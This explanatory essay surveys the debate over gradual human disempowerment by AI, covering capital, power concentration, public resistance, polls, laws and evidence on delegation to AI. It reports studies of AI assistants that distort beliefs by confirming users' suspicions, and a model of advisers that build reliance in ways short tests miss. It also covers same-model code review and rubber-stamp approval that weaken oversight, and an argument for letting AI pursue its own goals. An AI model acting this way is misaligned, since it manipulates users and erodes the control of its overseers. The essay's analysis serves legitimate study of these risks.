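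Duvenaud is less sure than Krueger. He thinks the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In these problems, everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has a reason not to. His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might race to make threats they cannot take back, while states with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated deal for fear that it would eventually ruin them. Human history gives little guidance, because smarter negotiators have generally faced smarter opponents with better weapons.

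Good advice also doesn't help people who don't want it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that Hugo Chávez imposed price controls as president of Venezuela even though he could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him the controls would harm the country. Byrnes half-seriously proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that satisfies people's preferences will not create wisdom they lack. For example, a religious community that heard an AI system was talking members out of their faith would switch to a different system.

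This point is strong for voters, who often have little to gain from finding out that they are wrong, but weaker for Greenblatt's directors, who would be asking about their own jobs. But Chávez also stayed in power until his death, so a leader can ignore good advice about the country and still follow good advice about keeping office. Honest advisers may therefore protect the powerful much better than they protect everyone else.

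### Living off capital

People who lost their jobs to AI could still own land, shares and businesses. In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett compared them to retirees, who live comfortably on savings, investments and state payments. He expects the law to protect their property even if AI systems become far more powerful than people. Everyone else in a country could easily overpower any one resident today, but most people do not live in fear of this because society enforces laws against murder and theft.

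Ian Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitats. This comparison may be too pessimistic because, unlike chimpanzees, humans would write the first laws and build the first AI systems. Turner's other objection is harder to answer. If AI systems earn a better return on their capital than people do, they will eventually own nearly all of it.

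Suppose that people own 99% of all capital and earn 5% a year, while AI systems own 1% and earn 10%. If both reinvest everything, the AI systems will own more than people after about 99 years. If the economy grows much faster and the returns are 20% and 40%, this would take about 30 years. People would spend some of their returns on food and housing, so AI systems would overtake them sooner.

Governments could prevent this by refusing to let AI systems own capital, which is the property condition again, or people could prevent it by having AI systems invest on their behalf and earning the same returns. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) questions whether ordinary owners could keep up, because it is hard to buy a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. An index fund, which spreads its investors' money over many listed companies,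 works well when most of the future's big companies are already listed. Someone who bought shares in every British canal in 1820 would have owned a good part of the country's transport but had no stake in the railways that came later.

Another defender of the hypothesis pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in the leading AI companies while those companies were private. Critics replied that AI systems would face the same restriction, and that the people allowed to invest early, with good AI advice, would gain at the expense of both AI systems and other people. The critics thereby defend the claim that some humans would keep economic power, but they abandon the comparison with retirees, most of whom are not early investors.

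Retirees are also more exposed than workers if the law stops protecting their property. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. If nearly everyone lived on capital, a single change to property law or taxation could ruin most of the population. One critic answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but a state that seized everyone's property today would still need them to work.

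In Duvenaud's analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who work honestly on their behalf, and a few even own index funds. But governments and companies keep bidding for the land or taxing it, and the representatives cannot create wealth as fast as people who have no monkeys to look after. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. Duvenaud concedes that the scenario depends on many factors. For example, a zoning law that protected the forest would stop it. The analogy therefore works best as a warning about what happens when owners cannot influence the law.

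Owners might also keep legal ownership of their wealth but lose the ability to direct it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from organisations that have collected customs since roughly the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money. The present king keeps some formal control but has almost no say in practice. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power through a quiet, gradual process. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. The commenter concluded that the closest parallel would be a violent AI takeover in some countries and a peaceful surrender in the rest.

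Shareholders are better off than the king in one respect, because they still receive the profits. The LessWrong commenter who proposed the three conditions used this as an argument against the hypothesis. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do from day to day, but the companies still make money for them. Shareholders would lose out only if something also cut them off from the profits or made the profits useless, and the commenter could not see what would do that.

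### Power held by a few people or by nobody

In these exchanges, the critics often end up defending a future that few people would want. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned of this future in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She called it extreme power concentration, in which a small elite gains de facto control over global political and economic decisions, possibly gradually instead of through a coup. *Extreme power concentration* argues that this could happen even if AI reliably does what its operators want, because the operators would no longer need most other people. The resulting states might be more stable and more totalitarian than any before them.

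*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* uses the distinction to set three conditions for a convincing version of the hypothesis: it should not depend crucially on misaligned AI, it should end with all humans losing power, and it should be about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. The post reports finding no version that meets all three. It takes seriously a scenario in which AI is somewhat misaligned but does not actively seek power, as in Christiano's account of systems that pursue measurable targets, but considers it only possibly plausible.

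An example shows how most people could lose influence while owners kept theirs. Company A spends $5,000 a month on one human worker and $5,000 on five AI workers. Company B spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors would invest in company B, and company A would probably go bankrupt. The human worker would lose their job, but company B's owners would still be in charge of it.

Greenblatt accepts this result. He notes that feeding everyone on Earth costs around 1% of the world economy, and would cost a smaller share if AI made the economy much larger. The remaining owners could therefore keep everyone else alive without losing much competitiveness. He adds that the typical person should not find this reassuring, because nobody would be able to make the owners do it.

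Rule by a few people might also be only a stage before humans lose control entirely. One of the paper's authors suggested that some leaders would accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does as it pleases. Leaders who refused would have to compete with those who had accepted, and might have to take the same bargain to survive that long. This is one of the better explanations of how the people at the top could lose control while their AI systems obeyed them. It is still speculative, since a leader who expected to live for centuries, or who cared about their grandchildren, might well refuse.

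People disagree about how much the distinction matters. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review argued that gradual disempowerment would not by itself be an existential threat, because humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone else. Another commenter found this disgusting. For almost everyone alive, the two outcomes could be equally bad.

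The distinction matters more for prevention. Hadshar recommends drawing on centuries of experience with checks and balances, and giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Such measures could stop a president or a company from seizing power, but they would do less about competition that pushes every branch and company to hand decisions to AI, and might even add to it. A small ruling group could also change its mind or split, leaving some chance of recovery that would not exist if no human could direct the AI systems.

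### AI as a normal technology

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that AI will be able to do nearly everything people do, perhaps within a few years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it and that its effects will arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

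Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. A laboratory can announce a better model overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Electrification was also slow. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades as well.

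They also expect human work to change instead of disappearing. More and more jobs would consist of controlling AI: specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. A supervisor may not need to be smarter than the AI, just as a crane operator does not need to be stronger than the crane. Engineers already know many ways to keep powerful systems within limits, such as restricting their permissions and installing circuit breakers. Companies have a commercial reason to use these methods, because a system nobody can control is usually a bad product.

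The prediction of slow change is about adoption, so rapid progress in the laboratory would not refute it. A model can improve a great deal without any hospital changing its procedures. A better test is how much work organisations delegate to AI, and whether law, medicine and government are changing as fast as the software.

Even with slow adoption, supervision will keep people in charge only if the supervisors can understand the work and overrule the AI. The auditors in the fourth stage of the tax office example have the kind of job Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their jobs are secure, but the office has lost most of its effective control.

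Commercial incentives help with some of this. A bank will quickly correct an AI system that loses it money, but it has less reason to correct one that makes money by confusing customers. No single bank has a reason to worry about whether its industry could still operate without AI. Slow adoption would give regulators and the public time to notice such problems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would gradually weaken the ability of regulators and the public to respond. A slower process would give them more chances to act before that happened.

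### Whether losing power would be bad

Some people accept that humans would lose power but deny that this would necessarily be bad. Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. The economy grew, so individual aristocrats did not have to become poorer, and most other people eventually became better off. He thinks AI systems with goals of their own could likewise trade peacefully with humans, to the benefit of both.

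Barnett also argues that AI systems might be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. If so, a future in which they flourish could be good even if humans had a small share of the power. He would let AI systems pursue their own goals as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, as parents do with their children when they grow up. He finds it more plausible to draw a moral line between beings that can feel and those that cannot than between humans and machines.

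Turner asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better, and what "lawfully" would mean if humans could no longer enforce the law. Barnett answered both questions by pointing to property and legal protection, so the hopeful part of this view depends on the argument about capital.

Duvenaud was blunter with someone who had also proposed treating AI systems as people and sharing control with them. He asked whether this was "just complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over", and if so, whether he could have all of that person's belongings. People can make any outcome desirable by changing their values to fit it. He expects whoever takes over to be pleased about it and to consider their own interests. He worries that they might not consider human interests too, especially if humans did not seem to care. Mowshowitz is also sceptical of plans to hand over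 control deliberately, and has yet to see one with much chance of avoiding human extinction.

Duvenaud's reply does not refute Barnett's moral claim. If AI systems can suffer or flourish, people have reasons to care about them whether or not the systems care about people in return. But that does not mean humans should give up the means to protect themselves. Britain's aristocrats kept much of their wealth as they lost power, while the new government in Russia confiscated the nobility's estates in 1917. Humans who had given up control could hope for the British outcome but would have little ability to bring it about.

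## The argument that societies would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects opposition from people who would lose jobs, status or freedom to AI, a much larger group than the company directors and shareholders who might also object to losing control. In August 2026, Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published this critique of two accounts of gradual catastrophe. One is the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In the other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption add up until society collapses.

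Jedlička's main complaint is that both accounts include only positive feedback, which strengthens a change, as when companies spend their gains from automation on lobbying for more of it. In his view, they leave out negative feedback, which works against a change, as when dismissed staff vote for a party that promises limits, so people appear in the accounts as "relatively static onlookers".

That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. But they hardly discuss whether people would use these methods more as they noticed they were losing influence. For example, a union that expects to have no bargaining power in five years has a good reason to strike now.

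Jedlička also borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. One possible reply, based on Critch's production web, is that a company may go through the door because its rivals already have.

### How opposition could build

Jedlička's explanation starts with the idea that people respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can have large effects even if the belief is wrong. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a firm might dismiss 400 people because of a bad investment while the local newspaper blames AI. Jedlička notes that the true cause of such layoffs matters less politically than whom the public holds responsible.

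Opposition could therefore be much larger than the harm AI has done so far. It could also be much smaller, because if people lose influence while their living standards rise, many may see the whole process as progress.

Anger has little effect until people organise, which social scientists call mobilisation. They need money, organisations, a political opening and a shared account of what is wrong. Jedlička's example is Marxism, which began as an analysis of industrial society and became a programme for mass movements. It also provoked countermobilisation, as conservatives, social democrats and fascists organised against it. He imagines a similar split over AI between "AI-loyalists", such as people employed by AI companies or their many suppliers, and "anti-AI radicals" who had lost their work or autonomy. He thinks the radicals could organise better than earlier victims of automation, because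 many of them would be highly skilled professionals.

The third mechanism is psychological reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that people feel someone is taking away. A patient might ignore an AI health coach's sensible advice because it keeps giving orders. But people also become attached to machines. Jedlička describes a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who grew up with such companions might defend AI rather than resist it.

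Jedlička acknowledges that none of these mechanisms determines which side would win. He offers them as reasons to expect several possible futures, including different ones in different countries, instead of a single smooth decline. He does not estimate how likely any of these futures is.

### An upheaval before the technology arrives

In discussions of AI, the "singularity" usually means the point when AI starts improving so fast that life changes beyond recognition. Jedlička distinguishes this technological singularity from what he calls the social singularity, an upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI. Expectation alone could cause this upheaval, even if the technology were years away or never came.

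Suppose most people in a country become convinced that AI will take nearly all jobs within five years. Students abandon whole professions, unions strike for guarantees, and a new party wins an election by promising to shut down the largest data centres. AI at that point might still be unable to do most of those jobs. Jedlička reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a slow regulator would not count.

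A prediction of the singularity could thus provoke people to prevent it. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the technology might arrive anyway. A government that crushed the revolt might even entrench the existing order for decades.

The argument matters mainly because of when the revolt would happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose their leverage as AI replaces them. A revolt in anticipation of this would come earlier, while the state still needed human soldiers and companies still needed human staff. But the argument is hard to test. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out suddenly, so decades of quiet would not refute him.

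### The machine-breakers

Jedlička's main historical evidence comes from England. Textile workers known as the Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He concludes that a transition to a society ruled by technology is unlikely to happen without at least some attempts at serious revolt, but he concedes that the direct effects of these past revolts were often short-lived.

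The Luddites failed to stop the machines. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops to the affected counties. Britain had a few thousand power looms at the time and about 100,000 some twenty years later.

The farm labourers did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on their old scale after the riots. Farm labour was cheap, so a farmer who gave up the machine lost little and no longer had to worry about arson. But steam-powered threshing became common later in the century.

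Over the following hundred years, British workers did gain a great deal of power, including legal unions, shorter hours and the vote. They did so while working in mechanized factories that could not run without them. This history supports Jedlička's prediction of unrest, but it gives more support to Kulveit and colleagues' account of what made workers powerful. If AI could run the factories and replace the troops, modern Luddites would be in a worse position than the original ones.

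### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show that many Americans already have concerns about AI that could motivate resistance. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February but let people say that they were unsure. Even with that option, 63% answered "too quickly" and 16% said they were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

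In November, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their samples can be badly biased. The table gives the AP-NORC result and three of the surveys he compared.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
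| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | Does growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in between |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
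| Ipsos, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good (other answers omitted) |

The remaining two surveys, by Gallup with Bentley University (3,270 adults, May 4 to 11) and by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320 adults, June 16 to July 19), also found more negative views than positive ones. Opinion has become more negative. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and they now do so by more than five to one. Pew has since changed the introduction to the question, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

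In another poll, in September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among respondents, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. The question is only about the danger, so it probably encourages concern. People can also be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

The most relevant result for the handover of decisions is from the AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. But these people have no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while about a fifth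 preferred each party.

Meanwhile, people are using AI more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults using it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share never using it there fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Both Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report growing use alongside negative views.

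This is a problem for Jedlička's argument, because passive loss of control does not require anyone to like AI. The tax officials approve the drafts to meet a quota, and they would do so even if they had told a pollster that AI was developing too fast. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press was worried and expected self-driving trucks to take his job, but for now he was not trying to stop them. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

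### Votes and contracts

Some communities have also voted against data centres. On November 3, 2026, there were 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten US states. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, five communities, including Piqua and Granville, banned data centres outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the other measures were only advisory.

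These votes changed where companies can build, but voters complained mainly about electricity, water, land and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, likewise attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and connects them to a campaign that Black environmental organisers have fought for years. A clinic in Piqua can still let an AI system running on computers in another state choose which patients to see first. The bans would affect such decisions only if they spread far enough to make computing scarce or expensive.

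On the other hand, Jedlička would point out that people who organise against a noisy data centre may later oppose the AI it runs. Data centres are already an issue in national politics. Sherrod Brown made them a central part of his successful campaign for the Senate in Ohio, and in an October poll 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more.

Unions have come closer to limiting delegation itself. In June 2026, film and television actors ratified a four-year contract that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that over 90% of those voting approved it, though about 19% of eligible members voted. There was no strike this time, but actors and writers had both gone on strike against the studios in 2023. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's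 AI labor deal* describes an agreement that gives workers a say in how the hospital group uses AI.

The clearest and smallest limit is a three-year contract that workers at Solid State Books in Washington, D.C., approved in October 2026. Under the contract, AI may enhance their work but may not replace it. It covers seven people, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.

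Even a clause like this protects jobs better than it protects human control. The shop could let an AI system decide which books to order, how to price them and what to put in the window, as long as the same seven people kept their jobs. In the tax office example, a ban on replacing staff would have prevented the fourth stage but not the third, in which officials keep their jobs but stop making decisions. Kaiser's approach seems more promising for keeping control, because workers who have a say in how their employer uses AI could demand time to check the AI's work.

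### What the new laws limit

Legislators have also responded, but mostly by regulating the safety of AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

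All three laws could apply to the company that built the tax office's AI, but none would stop the office from letting its last human assessors retire. Nobody would have to report a loss of skills spread over fifteen years, because it would not count as an incident.

The European Union's AI Act sets safety rules for general-purpose models and also regulates uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must design these high-risk systems so that a person can monitor them, override their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act specifies that those people should be aware of automation bias.

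On paper, these rules limit the handover of decisions. Whether they preserve effective control depends on details such as how many cases each person has to check in a day, which the Act does not limit. The rules probably would not cover tax assessment, because the Act's preamble says that systems tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like these to as late as December 2027.

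Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more useful AI becomes, the more a company gains by finding a way around such a rule. For example, a bank could have one employee approve 2,000 loan decisions a day and describe this as human oversight.

### Whether AI could prevent protest

Jedlička also has to answer an argument in the paper he criticises. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with advanced AI to predict unrest and shut it down before it can put pressure on anyone. For example, organising a strike takes weeks of messages and meetings. A system that read the messages could identify the most active organisers, and the government could arrest them, or have their employers promote them, before the first meeting.

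Companies could instead try to change public opinion. The paper's precedent is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and attitudes to smoking. AI could make such campaigns cheaper and tailor them to each person.

The tobacco example supports both sides. The industry's campaign delayed restrictions for a long time and probably cost millions of lives, but it eventually failed. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen from over 40% in the mid-1960s to little more than 10%. Doctors, journalists and courts that the industry did not control made this possible, and the worry is that AI could weaken all of them at once.

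So far, there is little sign that AI companies can make the public like their product. They have become some of the richest companies in the world since 2021, but American opinion has turned sharply against AI over the same period. No government yet has a police force or army that could function without people. The argument that AI would prevent protest is about a later period than Jedlička's argument, so they could both be right. If so, the disagreement is about whether people will act while they still can. They would have to give up useful services, and perhaps rising wages, to prevent a loss that most had not yet felt.

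### Telling delay from reversal

Resistance could delay the loss of human control without preventing it. If protests and laws meant that a country's tax office reached the fifth stage in 2045 instead of 2035, its citizens would gain ten years in which they might find a solution.

In a reversal, an office in the fourth stage would hire and train new assessors, give them the authority and time to decide cases, and still be doing so ten years later, even though AI had become cheaper and more accurate. A lasting limit would also refute the idea that drift is inevitable. For example, the office might stay in the second stage for decades while AI that could replace its officials was readily available.

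The measures adopted in 2026 will provide some early tests. The bookshop contract expires in about 2029 and the actors' contract in 2030. If employers then insist on removing the AI clauses because competitors without them have lower costs, the clauses will have delayed delegation by a few years. If unions keep them and other industries copy them, that would be better evidence for Jedlička. The Ohio bans will have done little to prevent delegation if developers build the same data centres elsewhere.

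Organisations sometimes bring back human staff because an AI system has made too many mistakes, and they may hand the work over again once a better system is available. It would be stronger evidence of social resistance if workers, customers or voters made an organisation take back decisions that AI was making well.

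## How far decisions have already been handed over

Researchers have measured how much people use AI far more often than whether people still control it. For example, Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, a tool in which the company's AI writes and runs software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That figure doesn't measure effective control, which depends on whether those users could explain the resulting software, fix it or manage without the tool.

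### Conversations with an AI assistant

The most detailed evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), whose four authors include Duvenaud and another author of the gradual disempowerment paper. They used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with its assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The models summarised the results, so the researchers did not have to read private conversations.

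The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or draft a public comment that they submit even though it misstates their position.

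This definition is much narrower than gradual disempowerment, because it concerns a single situation. It also excludes many lost skills. For example, a sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where the ship is and can steer it.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, and rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up facts. For value judgements, the potential is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the assistant, and for actions, it is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

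A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for their potential for disempowerment. If the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written. In validation, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. The rates are therefore approximate.

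| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for delegated value judgements or delegated actions | Lower, but above 1 in 10,000 for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
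| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Moderate or severe potential was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Severe cases were rare, but the researchers calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

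The assistant distorted beliefs mostly by confirming what users already suspected, such as that colleagues were spying on them, and seldom by inventing something. The users then built on its answers. Other users asked what to write to a partner, apparently sent the assistant's text word for word, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

To look for a trend, the researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models. People also talked more about personal topics over this period, but the share rose within those topics too. Another possible cause is a change in who gives ratings. As models make fewer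 basic mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. A company that trained its assistant to earn a thumbs up might therefore train it to disempower people. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

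The study does not compare these users with people who did not ask an AI assistant, and a friend might have confirmed the same suspicion about the colleagues. It also covers only one company's users. Because it looks at each conversation separately, it could not detect someone who asked for advice about one decision in March and about every decision by December.

### How reliance could grow

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this kind of change over time. It examines the common-sense view that an AI system that can only give advice is safe because people are free to ignore it. In Oberman's example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver has the same goals but can no longer find the way alone.

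In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round, it becomes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person follows the advice 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), with η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02. After one round, ε is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 19%. It passes 50% after seven rounds and levels off at about 83%. If the adviser then stopped building reliance, ε would take more than 100 rounds to fall back to 10%.

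Oberman defines a person's power as what they could be sure of achieving no matter what the adviser said. He proves that this power never increases as ε grows, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. The adviser may have a reason to make ε grow. If it earns approval in every round, building reliance benefits it only when the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy never includes building reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, so a company that tested the adviser for fifteen rounds would find nothing wrong.

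A fixed limit on ε would cap how much power the person could lose, and resetting the relationship's memory often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo the effects of advice the person had already followed.

Oberman's proof concerns an idealised adviser, and he has not measured real ones. He calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It also leaves out the loss of unaided skill, which would make long reliance worse. But the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that one of the equation's assumptions is realistic, since users sometimes approve of conversations that could disempower them.

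### Code and research at AI companies

Workplace delegation to AI agents (AI systems that use tools to take actions) has gone furthest in software. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's service for outside developers, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent.

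AI companies have delegated much of their programming to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's share as 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and reports that Google's engineers had to approve that code.

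There is less information about research. In an internal poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce roughly four times as much, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports Anthropic's warning that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic did not think then that AI could design and train its own successor.

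The team behind Claude Code has handed over more of its work than most. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product, and that by July 2026 an agent in the team's chat software was responsible for 65% of its product engineering changes. The team now tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Several agents look for bugs in each change, and others vote on whether the bugs are real.

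This works by the team's own measures. The number of changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, and the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. But the team undoes a change only when somebody notices a problem. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) points out that the AI reviewers are all the same model that wrote the changes, so they may miss the same problems. In a small sample from this one developer's work, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29.

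The team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This was true of large programs before AI, but someone had usually written each part and could explain it. Without such people, a company depends more on the AI to explain the code it wrote.

OpenAI has run at least one project with "0% human code or review", according to a talk described in Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege*. People looked at the code only after the AI had added it, if at all. *The Greenfield Privilege* argues that this suits new projects where nobody is teaching anybody, but that on many teams people also learn through code review.

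*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that, outside the AI companies, people still make almost nine in ten of the later changes to code that agents wrote. Some of these people probably had AI help that does not appear in the data, but the finding is still fairly direct evidence of effective control, because it concerns whether people can change what the AI produced.

### Approval without review

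A company can require a person to approve everything an AI agent does and still have little control over it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people at banks and similar firms approve as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than company policy says. The paper recommends checking how long approvals take, how often people change or reject a proposal, and whether they catch errors that a tester has planted.

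Anthropic has similarly made auto mode the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without thinking, since most commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to consider larger decisions.

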